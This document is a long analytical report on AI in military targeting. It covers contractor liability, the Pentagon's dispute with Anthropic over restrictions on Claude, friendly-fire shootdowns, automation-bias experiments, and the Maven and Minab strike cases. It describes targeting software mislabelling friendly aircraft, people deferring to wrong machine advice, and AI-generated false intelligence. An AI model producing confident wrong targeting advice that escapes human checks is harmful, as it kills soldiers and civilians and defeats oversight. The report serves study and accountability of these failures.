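The US Supreme Court's April 2026 decision in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* may have reopened the question. The case concerned a 2016 suicide bombing at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old Army specialist, confronted the bomber, who detonated his vest, killing five people and wounding 17. Hencely suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries. The bomber worked on the base under a contract held by Fluor. An Army investigation found that Fluor had failed to supervise him and had let him check out tools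 he did not need, which he used to make the bomb.

The lower courts had thrown out Hencely's suit under a rule that protected contractors working under military command in combat, even if they had disobeyed instructions. The Supreme Court rejected that rule six to three. It read *Boyle* as protecting a contractor only where the government had told it to do what the victim complains of. Justice Clarence Thomas added that the government's interest in combat could block a suit, if at all, only where the conduct was effectively the military's own. The ruling lets Hencely pursue his claim, which he has not yet won.

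The majority's reasoning counts against *Bentzlin*, although it did not mention *Bentzlin* or *Koohi* and the case was about supervising a worker, not designing a weapon. A missile with a manufacturing defect departs from what the government ordered, much as Fluor allegedly departed from its instructions. *Koohi* is easier to defend, because the Navy itself decided to fire on the airliner. A claim that targeting software mislabelled a fighter because of poor training data would probably be closer to *Bentzlin*, while a claim about a casualty weight that the Army had chosen would still fail.

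Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, feared that Fluor would defend itself by blaming the military and would demand sensitive documents and testimony from commanders. A supplier of targeting software would have even more reason to do so, since an officer approved the shot and others may have changed the settings. Under the majority's ruling, courts could still dismiss particular cases because the evidence is secret. Even so, Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) expected suppliers to reconsider their risks and prices.

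### Anthropic's refusal and the Pentagon's response

While the courts were deciding how far suppliers are liable for military work, the Pentagon was trying to stop suppliers from limiting that work. Its main dispute was with Anthropic, over the model Claude. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives a detailed history of the dispute.

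American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always prohibited using it for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon demanded terms that would allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could cause.

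Defense Secretary Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave the company three days to agree. He said the Pentagon would otherwise designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The court observed that the threats conflict, since the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

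Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, though the Pentagon and others had up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation the same day and told military contractors to stop doing any business with the company. A Pentagon official argued in a memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, and accused the company of seeking "an approval role in the operational decision chain". The official later explained that Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions to its two restrictions if the Pentagon called in real time.

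If that account is accurate, the Pentagon reasonably objected to the arrangement, because a crew facing missiles cannot wait for a company to answer the phone. The fear of sabotage had much less support. The restrictions existed only in the contract, and the court found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once the military has deployed it, or see what users ask it.

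Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts under different laws, and the results conflict. On 27 August the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company on most of its claims. It held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, although the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority held that weighing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, two of the judges had stressed that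 nobody can fully predict how such a model will behave, and one of them, Neomi Rao, called it "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the full court has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

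Other companies have accepted broader terms. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight of them, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their technology on classified networks for "lawful operational use". In a letter to Hegseth in July, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained that the department had disclosed almost nothing else about the contracts and asked for their full text. Trump made the Pentagon's position general policy when he signed NSPM-11 on 5 June. The memorandum directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against that policy, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026).

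### Whether a supplier should answer for uses it cannot restrict

Responsibility usually depends on control, and the Pentagon has insisted that it has control. After an early ruling in the government's favour, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that military authority and operational control belong to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company" (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). If a friendly pilot is killed, a government that takes this view can hardly argue that the company should have prevented the use. Anthropic could not have known about that use. If the company had also warned that the model was unfit for the task, holding it liable would punish it for a decision it had opposed. Under *Boyle*, such a warning would help to protect the company from liability.

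A supplier controls how it makes a product, even if it cannot control how customers use it. A carmaker cannot stop people from driving at night, but it still has to fit working headlights. The evidence that cleared Anthropic of planning sabotage also supports holding the supplier liable. If a deployed model cannot change by itself and the army has not altered it, any flaw in the model was there when the supplier delivered it. The army tests each new version, but the supplier knows far more about the training data. Amodei based the company's restrictions on its knowledge of the models' "edge cases, and failure modes".

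A supplier can also decline to sell. Anthropic's experience shows that refusing can be very expensive, but the eight other companies that agreed to lawful operational use expect to be paid for it, and they know that lawful military uses include killing people. It would be odd if accepting every use both increased a company's earnings and reduced its liability.

The fairest rule is probably to hold the supplier liable for faults in the product and the state liable for choices about its use. If a model labels a friendly fighter as a missile because of poor training images, the supplier should be liable whatever the contract says about permitted uses, since a restriction on use would not have corrected the images. If the model identifies the fighter correctly but the software still recommends the shot because of the weight the army gave to casualties, the state should be liable. Liability is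 harder to assign when the army uses a general-purpose model for a task its maker never tested. If the maker said clearly that the model was unfit for the task, the army took the risk. If the maker knew of a danger and hid it to win the contract, it should share the liability.

For an American soldier, this division has a serious flaw, because *Feres* and the combat exclusion block the claim for the state's share. The soldier's family might recover damages if the training images were at fault, but only the standard benefits if the casualty weight was. That gives them a strong reason to blame the supplier, even where the army's choice mattered more. The supplier could not easily pass the cost back, because in *Stencel Aero Engineering v. United States* (1977) the Supreme Court refused to let a manufacturer recover from the government what it might have to pay an injured serviceman.

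A contract can solve part of this problem. A 1958 law allows the Pentagon to promise to cover a contractor's losses from unusually hazardous work. If the Pentagon forbids a supplier from restricting a dangerous use, it could agree to pay for the harm that use causes, while the supplier remains liable for defects it knew about and hid. A family with a valid claim against the supplier would then receive compensation at the Pentagon's expense. The terms of the eight agreements are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether any contains such a promise.

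## Can a human approver catch a wrong or unacceptable shot?

Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads American forces in the war, as promising that humans will "always make final decisions on what to shoot". He also said that AI tools had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. A person who makes the final decision is responsible for it only if they could have told a good recommendation from a bad one. Past shootdowns are the best evidence on whether crews can do this. In the cases where investigators have published their findings, the crews were dealing with mistaken identity rather than a risk that someone had knowingly accepted.

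### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March 2003 a missile hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew. On 2 April another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Between the two shootdowns, an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired at it.

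The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed all three incidents. In the two shootdowns, the software misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. These labels were decisive because Patriot crews in that war had orders to stop ballistic missiles and could fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence, but had no orders to defend against aircraft.

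According to MIT Technology Review, the crews worked from icons on the control station's screen that showed the computers' conclusions, not from the raw radar signal. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry reported that the icon for the Tornado showed an anti-radiation missile flying straight at the battery. The crew had about one minute to decide. They sent a coded identification signal and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. A missile would not have replied either, so the lack of a reply seemed to confirm the wrong label.

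In findings published in May 2004, the British board said it thought the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were too broad, since they covered types found worldwide and not just those Iraq might have had. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air picture. The Army had also trained them to react quickly and trust the system. The board believed that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado when it changed course.

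The Defense Science Board found similar problems across the force. The identification equipment "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The links between Patriot batteries, radar planes and warships were so weak that a battery could be "very much alone". The board considered the largely automatic operating procedure necessary under heavy missile attack but badly suited to a month with 41,000 friendly flights and only nine engagements of enemy missiles.

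When missiles are that rare, most alarms can be false even if the software is very accurate. The table shows what happens at three invented rates of mistaking friendly flights for missiles, assuming the software recognises all nine missiles.

| Friendly flights labelled as missiles | False alarms in 41,000 flights | Real missiles | Chance that an alarm is a friendly aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 82% |
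| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 9 | 31% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.41 | 9 | 4% |

In the first row, the software labels 99.9 per cent of friendly flights correctly, but about four in five of its alarms are false. To meet the 95 per cent firing rule from the earlier example, it could mislabel no more than about one friendly flight in 87,000. A crew told only that the software was 99.9 per cent accurate would trust alarms they ought to doubt.

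The Register (2004) relays a CBS report that crews saw incoming missiles that did not exist and friendly aircraft displayed as missiles, and wondered whether the tracks were real. But distrusting the screen in general does not help an operator work out which alarm is false.

Crews had even less chance to judge a shot when the system could fire by itself. War on the Rocks reports that the Army was running its batteries in automated mode. After White's death, commanders ordered a switch to manual mode, which the article credits with ending the shootdowns. The switch may well have helped, but Baghdad fell a week later, so manual mode had only a short test.

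John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, studied the Patriot for decades. CNAS (2017), the think tank that published his report, attributes the shootdowns to "a complex mix of human and machine failures". *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) criticises designers for automating tasks without enough thought for the work left to people, and the Army for drilling crews in routines when they needed the expertise to recognise that the system was wrong. An operator who normally only watches the system gets little practice for the rare occasions when it fails.

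*Machine Failing* (2024) looks for earlier causes in how armed forces buy and develop software. Besides the Patriot shootdowns and the Vincennes, it examines the 2017 collision between the destroyer USS John McCain and an oil tanker, which killed ten sailors. The Navy at first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software.

Neither the British board's published findings nor the American summary named anyone for punishment. That seems fair to the soldiers who shot down the Tornado, because they checked the one thing they could in the minute they had. The officials who had seen the identification equipment fail in repeated exercises are harder to excuse, because they had years to act.

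### USS Gettysburg

In the next case, investigators did blame the person who decided to fire. Shortly before midnight GMT on 21 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg launched two missiles at two F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed its target. The two crew had ejected seconds earlier and suffered minor injuries, according to the American Homefront Project (2025). The other missed the second jet, passing one or two plane-lengths behind it. The ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it, according to the investigation, as reported by Air Force Times.

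The ship had the latest version of Aegis, the combat system that the Vincennes also carried. Accounts of the investigation treat the launch as the captain's decision and do not describe Aegis as firing by itself.

The crew's screens showed the two jets as "unknown", and the team in the combat information centre believed they were anti-ship cruise missiles. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the ship's identification system was malfunctioning by then, as was the radar of the plane that watched the surrounding airspace. A helicopter landing had reduced the coverage of the ship's own radar, and the watch was changing shifts.

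The identification system had been failing for weeks, and the strike group had done little about it. Link 16, the data network that connects ships and fighters, had also been getting worse and had been down for about three hours that evening. The watch team still assumed that both systems were working, and wrongly believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. Given those beliefs, it was reasonable to conclude that an unknown object approaching the ship was probably a missile.

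Better preparation might have exposed those assumptions. A shortage of refuelling ships had cut the whole group's joint exercise from a planned ten days to two. The Gettysburg sailed with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. Its crew took no part in planning that night's strikes on Yemen, and members of the watch team did not understand when the aircraft would leave or how they would return.

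None of the published accounts gives the time the captain had before the first launch, but they do show how long it took to stop. At 11:25 p.m. the carrier group's legal adviser noticed friendly symbols on a track that the group had taken for a missile. A voice on the radio then said, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes, the group's battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire. The right identification had reached people who could have acted on it, but they didn't do so in time. This weakens the case for relying on a person "on the loop" to step in.

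It also weakens any defence based on the 0.7 per cent firing threshold, which was set on the assumption that there would be no time for a radio call. In this case the fighters could reach the group by voice, though it is unclear whether the captain had time to call them before he fired.

In *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), U.S. Fleet Forces Command blames three failures: too little joint training, a lack of cohesion across the group and a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser". Forceful backup means that subordinates speak up when a superior is about to make a mistake, and keep pressing until the superior listens. It matters because one approver can easily be wrong. If the rest of the team share the captain's mistaken view of the situation, or see the error but keep quiet, they add no check beyond the captain's own judgment.

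The investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". The Washington Times (2025) reports "multiple data points" suggesting that the aircraft were friendly. That evidence makes the captain easier to blame than the Patriot crew, who had an icon, a silent transponder and no network. The investigators also wrote that he had lost awareness of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it. He had earlier called his superiors to raise concerns when they reassigned some of the strike aircraft to air defence.

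It is harder to tell how much faulty equipment contributed to the shootdown. The Aviationist reports that no mechanical failure contributed, yet the same article lists the broken identification system among the causes and says the Navy later spent $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis. Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a blog post, claims that another network for sharing radar data was also out of order that night and would have ruled out the error. That claim goes too far, because the crew fired despite already having signs that the aircraft were friendly, but each broken system did remove a chance to notice the mistake.

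Accounts of the captain's departure also differ. Air Force Times reports that Captain Justin Hodges was relieved in January 2025. The Washington Times reports that he left after a standard two-year tour and that the public report does not specify whether he was fired for cause. Both accounts can be right, since naval officers also use "relieved" for a routine handover.

The Navy blacked out its accountability decisions in the published report and says only that it took "appropriate" action, so the public knows whom the investigators criticised but not what happened to them. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk that had built up in the group. The fighter crews were upset by what they saw as a lack of accountability, and details of the shootdown appeared on social media.

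### The Kuwaiti shootdowns

Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15E fighters in March 2026, early in the Iran war, as Toropin recounts. One of the pilots was back in combat about a month later when a surface-to-air missile hit his jet over Iran, according to CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down*.

No official findings on the cause appear to be public as of early December 2026, so it is unclear what the Kuwaiti crews saw, how long they had, what part automation played or whether anyone faced discipline. The three losses could have come from one false track reaching several launchers, which is the danger that integration adds, or from crews making the same mistake three times. Investigators would need the track data and firing records to tell which happened. The same questions remain open about the loss of the American F-16 on 4 December.

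### Experiments on following a machine's advice

An incident shows only what one crew did on one night, while experiments can show how often people follow bad advice, and why. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, traces automation bias to users, technical design and organisations. To illustrate the role of organisations, it compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis and finds that a service's doctrine and training can make crews more or less likely to defer to their system. The Navy's approach left more of the decision to people. Yet a month after CSET published the study in November 2024, the Navy's Gettysburg shot down one of the service's own aircraft, so keeping people involved does not always prevent friendly fire.

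The best-known experiments date from before 2025 and did not use today's models. In 1990, Charles Crocoll and Bruce Coury had people identify aircraft with a computer's help. Some received information about the aircraft, while others received a recommendation about what to do. When the computer was wrong, performance suffered more among those who received a recommendation. People who can't see the evidence and draw their own conclusion have little to check the computer's answer against.

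In a much larger study published in 2024, Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among the best informed. If soldiers are similar, a short introductory course could make officers trust AI more without improving their ability to judge its advice.

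Colin Holbrook and colleagues, also in 2024, tested more than 500 people on a simulated drone strike. Participants saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its mark and had to remember whether it was an enemy or a civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they could change the answer before deciding whether to fire. When the robot disagreed, people changed their answer in most cases. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent before the advice to about 50 per cent afterwards, which is no better than guessing.

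Changing an answer was sometimes reasonable. The images passed too quickly for anyone to be sure, and an unsure person has good reason to listen to an adviser who seems competent. The participants could not have known that the advice was random. A missile crew are in a similar position if nobody has told them how often the software is wrong in the conditions they face.

None of these studies reproduces the conditions in an air-defense battery or on a warship. Their participants were mostly civilians, with no commander beside them and no missile heading toward them. In Iraq, friendly aircraft also outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. An experiment in which half the targets are hostile cannot show whether an operator would stay alert through thousands of harmless tracks and then question the one false alarm.

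The question remains open for newer AI models. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that current evaluations reveal little about military settings, where people work under time pressure and within a hierarchy. It adds that developers optimise many language models to keep users engaged, which can encourage people to defer to the models. A chatbot that explains its recommendation fluently may be more persuasive than an icon on a Patriot display, but no more likely to be right.

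### The September 2026 hearing

On 16 September 2026, five witnesses similarly warned members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston.

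According to Lenta.ru's *Конгрессу США рассказали об опасном аспекте развития ИИ* (2026), a Russian summary of the Defense News version of the article, the person who decides needs enough time, information and authority to make a meaningful choice. The two sets of shootdowns failed to meet those conditions in different ways. The soldiers who fired at the Tornado had authority but lacked time and information. In the Gettysburg case, extra time alone would not have solved the problem, because the right information existed but did not reach the captain before he fired, and nobody used their authority to stop the shooting for almost five minutes.

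No Pentagon official or supplier was on the witness list, so the hearing gave mainly the critics' side. Human Rights Watch had already called for an immediate moratorium on AI as the basis for targeting decisions in *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026). Cooper's "seconds" refers to processes such as sifting data, and does not show that officers spend only seconds on each approval. An analyst who gets the data in seconds could use the time saved to examine the target more closely. Whether that happens depends on how many targets commanders expect the analyst to clear.

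A well-known +972 Magazine report, cited by Responsible Statecraft, described approvals that took a few seconds and amounted to "rubber-stamping". If the account is accurate, the approver's name on the record is poor evidence that anyone made a judgement.

### People without automation, and people too slow

Taking the software away would not end these mistakes. In the 2003 invasion, 17 per cent of American casualties during major combat came from friendly fire, according to CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the US military. Patriots killed one American in that period, so nearly all of those casualties had other causes. CNA also describes soldiers who mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men, and a helicopter crew who mistook a convoy of women and children for an attack they were expecting. The American pilots who shot down two Black Hawks in 1994 had misidentified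 them by eye.

Against missiles, people may also be too slow. A missile that flies at 1,000 metres per second and appears on radar 60 kilometres away arrives in one minute. If a crew spend 20 seconds checking the label, they have 40 seconds left to launch an interceptor and hit the missile. The delay makes a successful interception less likely. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* makes the same point about the Patriot, whose manufacturer describes it as automated with a human override.

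In 2003, speed helped Patriot batteries engage all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and a probable ninth, and none of the missiles killed anyone or caused damage. The board still wanted operators to have more control, because it expected future wars to involve missiles and aircraft at the same time. War on the Rocks questions whether the Army could have switched to manual mode if Iraq had posed a greater threat.

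A force can avoid part of this dilemma by doing the checking earlier. CNA found that armed forces had more success when they reduced the number of decisions operators had to make under pressure. For air defence, the Defense Science Board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft. A pilot who stays in the corridor does not depend on an operator reading an icon correctly within a minute. But corridors need a shared plan, which the Gettysburg's crew did not have, and an aircraft in trouble may have to leave its corridor.

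### Whether the approver can see the trade

All these checks are meant to catch a wrong identity, so they would not catch friendly losses that the system has accepted. In the launcher example, an alert officer with plenty of time could confirm that the launcher is hostile and that the map shows the friendly squad in the right place. Every check would succeed, and the officer could approve both weapons without learning that using the drone alone would cause far fewer expected casualties.

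There is little evidence that approvers are shown such a trade. Public demonstrations of Maven compare weapons on other measures. Nothing published about the Patriot or Gettysburg shootdowns suggests that anyone saw a figure for expected friendly deaths. A mistaken label would have made that figure useless anyway, because a fighter labeled as a missile would be counted as having no pilot.

The experiments don't answer this question either. Horowitz and Kahn's study and Holbrook's counted errors on images that each had a right answer, and a decision to accept a loss has no right answer of that kind. Crocoll and Coury's result comes closest to answering it, because it suggests that an approver shown only "rockets and drone" would be less able to object than one who also saw the facts behind the recommendation.

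Existing practice offers some indirect evidence. The danger-close procedure shows that armed forces can make a commander consider the risk to friendly troops even in urgent operations. But an approver may still accept the expected losses. Donald Rumsfeld approved every high-casualty air strike that commanders sent him during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The commanders may have already dropped the worst proposals because they knew he would see them, or his approval may have become a formality.

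Small Wars Journal (2026) warns that a final click can "become a ritual" when the operator has been awake for 18 hours and has seconds to respond. It suggests that the more important judgement may come earlier, when the commander sets the area, the rules of engagement, the confidence threshold and the conditions for calling off an attack. Judging in advance suits accepted losses better than mistaken ones, because a commander can decide beforehand how much risk to a squad is acceptable to destroy a launcher but cannot know which radar track will turn out to be a friendly jet.

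Those limits would protect the squad only if one of them capped friendly casualties and the software alerted the commander whenever a plan exceeded it.

Such alerts could leave more time for the strikes that need it. If a force hits 1,000 targets in a day and an officer spends two minutes reviewing each, the reviews take about 33 hours. If the software flags only the 50 plans that exceed an agreed risk to friendly troops, officers could spend 20 minutes on each, or about 17 hours in total. The other 950 would still need the legally required checks, and the flags would be only as accurate as the casualty estimates they rely on.

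An armed force could test whether a better display helps by showing two groups of trained officers the same launcher strike. Both groups would see each plan's kill probability and time to strike, but only one would see the expected friendly casualties. Two more groups could repeat the test with only 30 seconds to decide. If many more officers chose the drone when they saw the casualty estimate, it would be unfair to hold officers with the poorer display responsible for accepting the extra risk. If the choices barely changed, showing the estimate would not be enough to protect the squad, and the force would need a limit that approvers could not override.

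## Does AI targeting reduce losses?

A grieving family might accept that nobody is to blame for one death if the same software has prevented many others. Simpson and Müller think some deaths are tolerable when a weapon meets a fair standard of reliability, and Heller thinks critics must show that machines make mistakes more often than people do. Both arguments depend on how well the systems perform.

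Supporters say that machines identify targets better than people and do not tire. Software examines the tenth hour of drone video as closely as the first, while an analyst's attention fades. But software can detect more objects without establishing what they are. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) recounts that during the 2019 American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander then called in an attack. A survivor, Barakat, said he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. The friends died, and Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle that someone then wrongly treated as hostile.

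To prove that AI targeting reduces losses, as its supporters claim, researchers would have to compare strikes planned with and without the software, against similar targets and under the same rules of engagement. Independent investigators would count the civilian and friendly casualties from both. Commanders might save the software for harder targets, so the comparison would be fairest if researchers chose at random which targets it helps to assess.

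A study would also need to cover many strikes. If one strike in seven harms civilians and the software cuts that to one in ten, a study would need about 900 strikes with the software and 900 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. No such comparison appears to be public. The DoD Office of Inspector General lists a February 2026 evaluation of how the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency integrated Maven, but the report is classified.

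### Somalia before and after Maven

Airwars, a British group that monitors harm from air strikes, provides a rough substitute. In November 2026, Shabibi compared alleged American strikes in Somalia in the two years before and the two years after December 2017, when Maven reached a base there used by US special forces. The counts below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and the deaths per strike are calculated from them.

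| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

If the death rate had stayed at 0.39 per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So the rise in the number of strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the rise in deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

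The increase in deaths per strike is the less certain of the two. One in seven of 64 strikes is only about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. If the true share of harmful strikes had not changed, a gap this wide would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. A few very deadly strikes can also distort an average. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) reports that, by the Pentagon's account, two American strikes in Yemen in 2025 killed more than 140 civilians. That is more than the minimum civilian death toll for all four years in Somalia.

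Other changes could explain the rise on their own. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the requirement that American forces be nearly certain that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military began using private contractors more. In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), the version of the analysis for The Intercept, Shabibi finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm. That is a fair reading of the figures, but they don't show that Maven increased harm either, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

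The attribution of strikes is also uncertain. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that declared or likely American actions have killed 91 to 167 civilians since 2007. The two minimum counts add up to 104 in four years, more than the estimate's minimum of 91 for the whole period, which suggests that they include some strikes Airwars cannot firmly attribute to the United States.

The figures are also of little use for judging Maven as it is now, because computer vision has improved greatly since the first models. The journalist Katrina Manson reports that those models' detection accuracy was below 30 per cent in unfamiliar terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10 per cent. It is unclear whether that applied to Somalia, since engineers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone video from there.

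The published analysis includes no response from the Pentagon. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but gave no figures in the quoted reply. US Africa Command has disputed high counts in the past. The Intercept (2020) reported that in early 2020 the command acknowledged only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of operations in Somalia, a woman and a child killed in April 2018. If the true number is close to Airwars' estimate, the military's own records were too incomplete to show whether new software was helping.

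None of these counts includes friendly forces, and adding them could change the comparison. An American strike in Somalia on 28 September 2016, during the earlier period, killed up to 22 members of friendly forces, according to a photo caption in Shabibi's analysis. Adding them to the 25 civilians would bring the total before Maven to as many as 47. Without a similar count for the later period, nobody can tell whether friendly losses rose or fell after the software arrived.

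### How safer strikes can kill more people

Somalia also shows why harm per strike is not enough to judge a targeting system. Strikes there rose to 2.4 times their earlier number, so deaths per strike would have had to fall by 58 per cent to keep civilian deaths at 25.

A hypothetical force carries out 100 strikes a month before adopting AI targeting software. The software makes each strike half as dangerous to civilians and to the force's own troops, but it also finds enough targets for 300 strikes a month.

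| | Strikes a month | Civilian deaths per strike | Civilian deaths a month | Friendly casualties per strike | Friendly casualties a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the software | 100 | 0.40 | 40 | 0.02 | 2 |
| With the software | 300 | 0.20 | **60** | 0.01 | **3** |

If an AI targeting system halves civilian deaths and friendly casualties per strike but triples the number of strikes, both totals rise by half. The supplier could still truthfully advertise a 50 per cent reduction in harm per strike. With three times as many strikes, total harm falls only if harm per strike falls by more than two-thirds.

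The extra strikes might still save lives by destroying launchers that would have killed soldiers or civilians, replacing a bloodier ground assault or ending the war sooner. A full comparison would therefore count all the deaths in a campaign, including those the enemy causes. The Iran war offers little evidence that the strikes bring a quick end. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that American forces had struck 13,000 targets within a month, but Iran was still attacking US forces nearly nine months after the war began. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that militaries mainly use these systems to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. He thinks leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

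### The school in Minab

The American strike on the girls' school in Minab came on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that UN and Iranian officials counted at least 168 dead, more than 100 of them under 12. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) cites a later Bloomberg investigation that put the number of children killed at 123 or more. Livingstone describes one Tomahawk cruise missile, while Erfan describes two.

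The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Amnesty International found from satellite images that it had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. Several years before the war, an American intelligence analyst noticed the change and recorded it in a digital tool. But the tool wasn't linked to the official database the military uses to choose targets, so the correction never reached commanders. Bloomberg reported this in June, according to *Bloomberg узнало об ошибках США перед ударом по школе в Иране* (Шафирко, 2026), a Russian state broadcaster's summary.

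In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in a Pentagon review as saying that flawed intelligence, old satellite imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI had all contributed. The Ukrainian outlet Focus identifies the AI system as Maven. Erfan's headline goes too far in saying that the Pentagon blames AI, because overreliance on AI is one of four causes the officials listed and the Pentagon has not published the review.

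Public evidence does not show whether Maven proposed the school as a target, ranked it, or only displayed a target that people had already chosen. Planners without AI could have made the same mistake from the same database. The software may have contributed less directly, by letting a smaller staff process so many targets that nobody looked closely at this one. Amnesty saw the wall in satellite images, so a military analyst with recent images and enough time probably could have too.

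Nobody has shown that planners knew children were there and struck anyway, but whoever cut the time or staff for checks may have accepted a higher risk of mistakes. To find out, investigators would need to know when analysts last verified the target and how long the final review took.

Nobody appears to have faced public discipline for the strike. Trump blamed Iran before the investigation was complete, Erfan writes. Forty-six senators asked in March whether American forces had used AI in the strike and how they verify AI-generated targets, according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. The military opened an investigation that month and interviewed service members involved, but had still not released the results in July, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which relays a CNN report. Lawmakers again demanded the findings on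 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

By September, three senior Democratic senators wanted a wider inquiry. Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, asking them to give inspectors general unrestricted access to investigate two reported AI failures (IANS, *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, 2026). In one, at Minab, an AI targeting platform reportedly relied on outdated geographical data. In the other, the military called off an operation to intercept a target after Special Operations Command Pacific had circulated intelligence that may have contained false information generated by AI.

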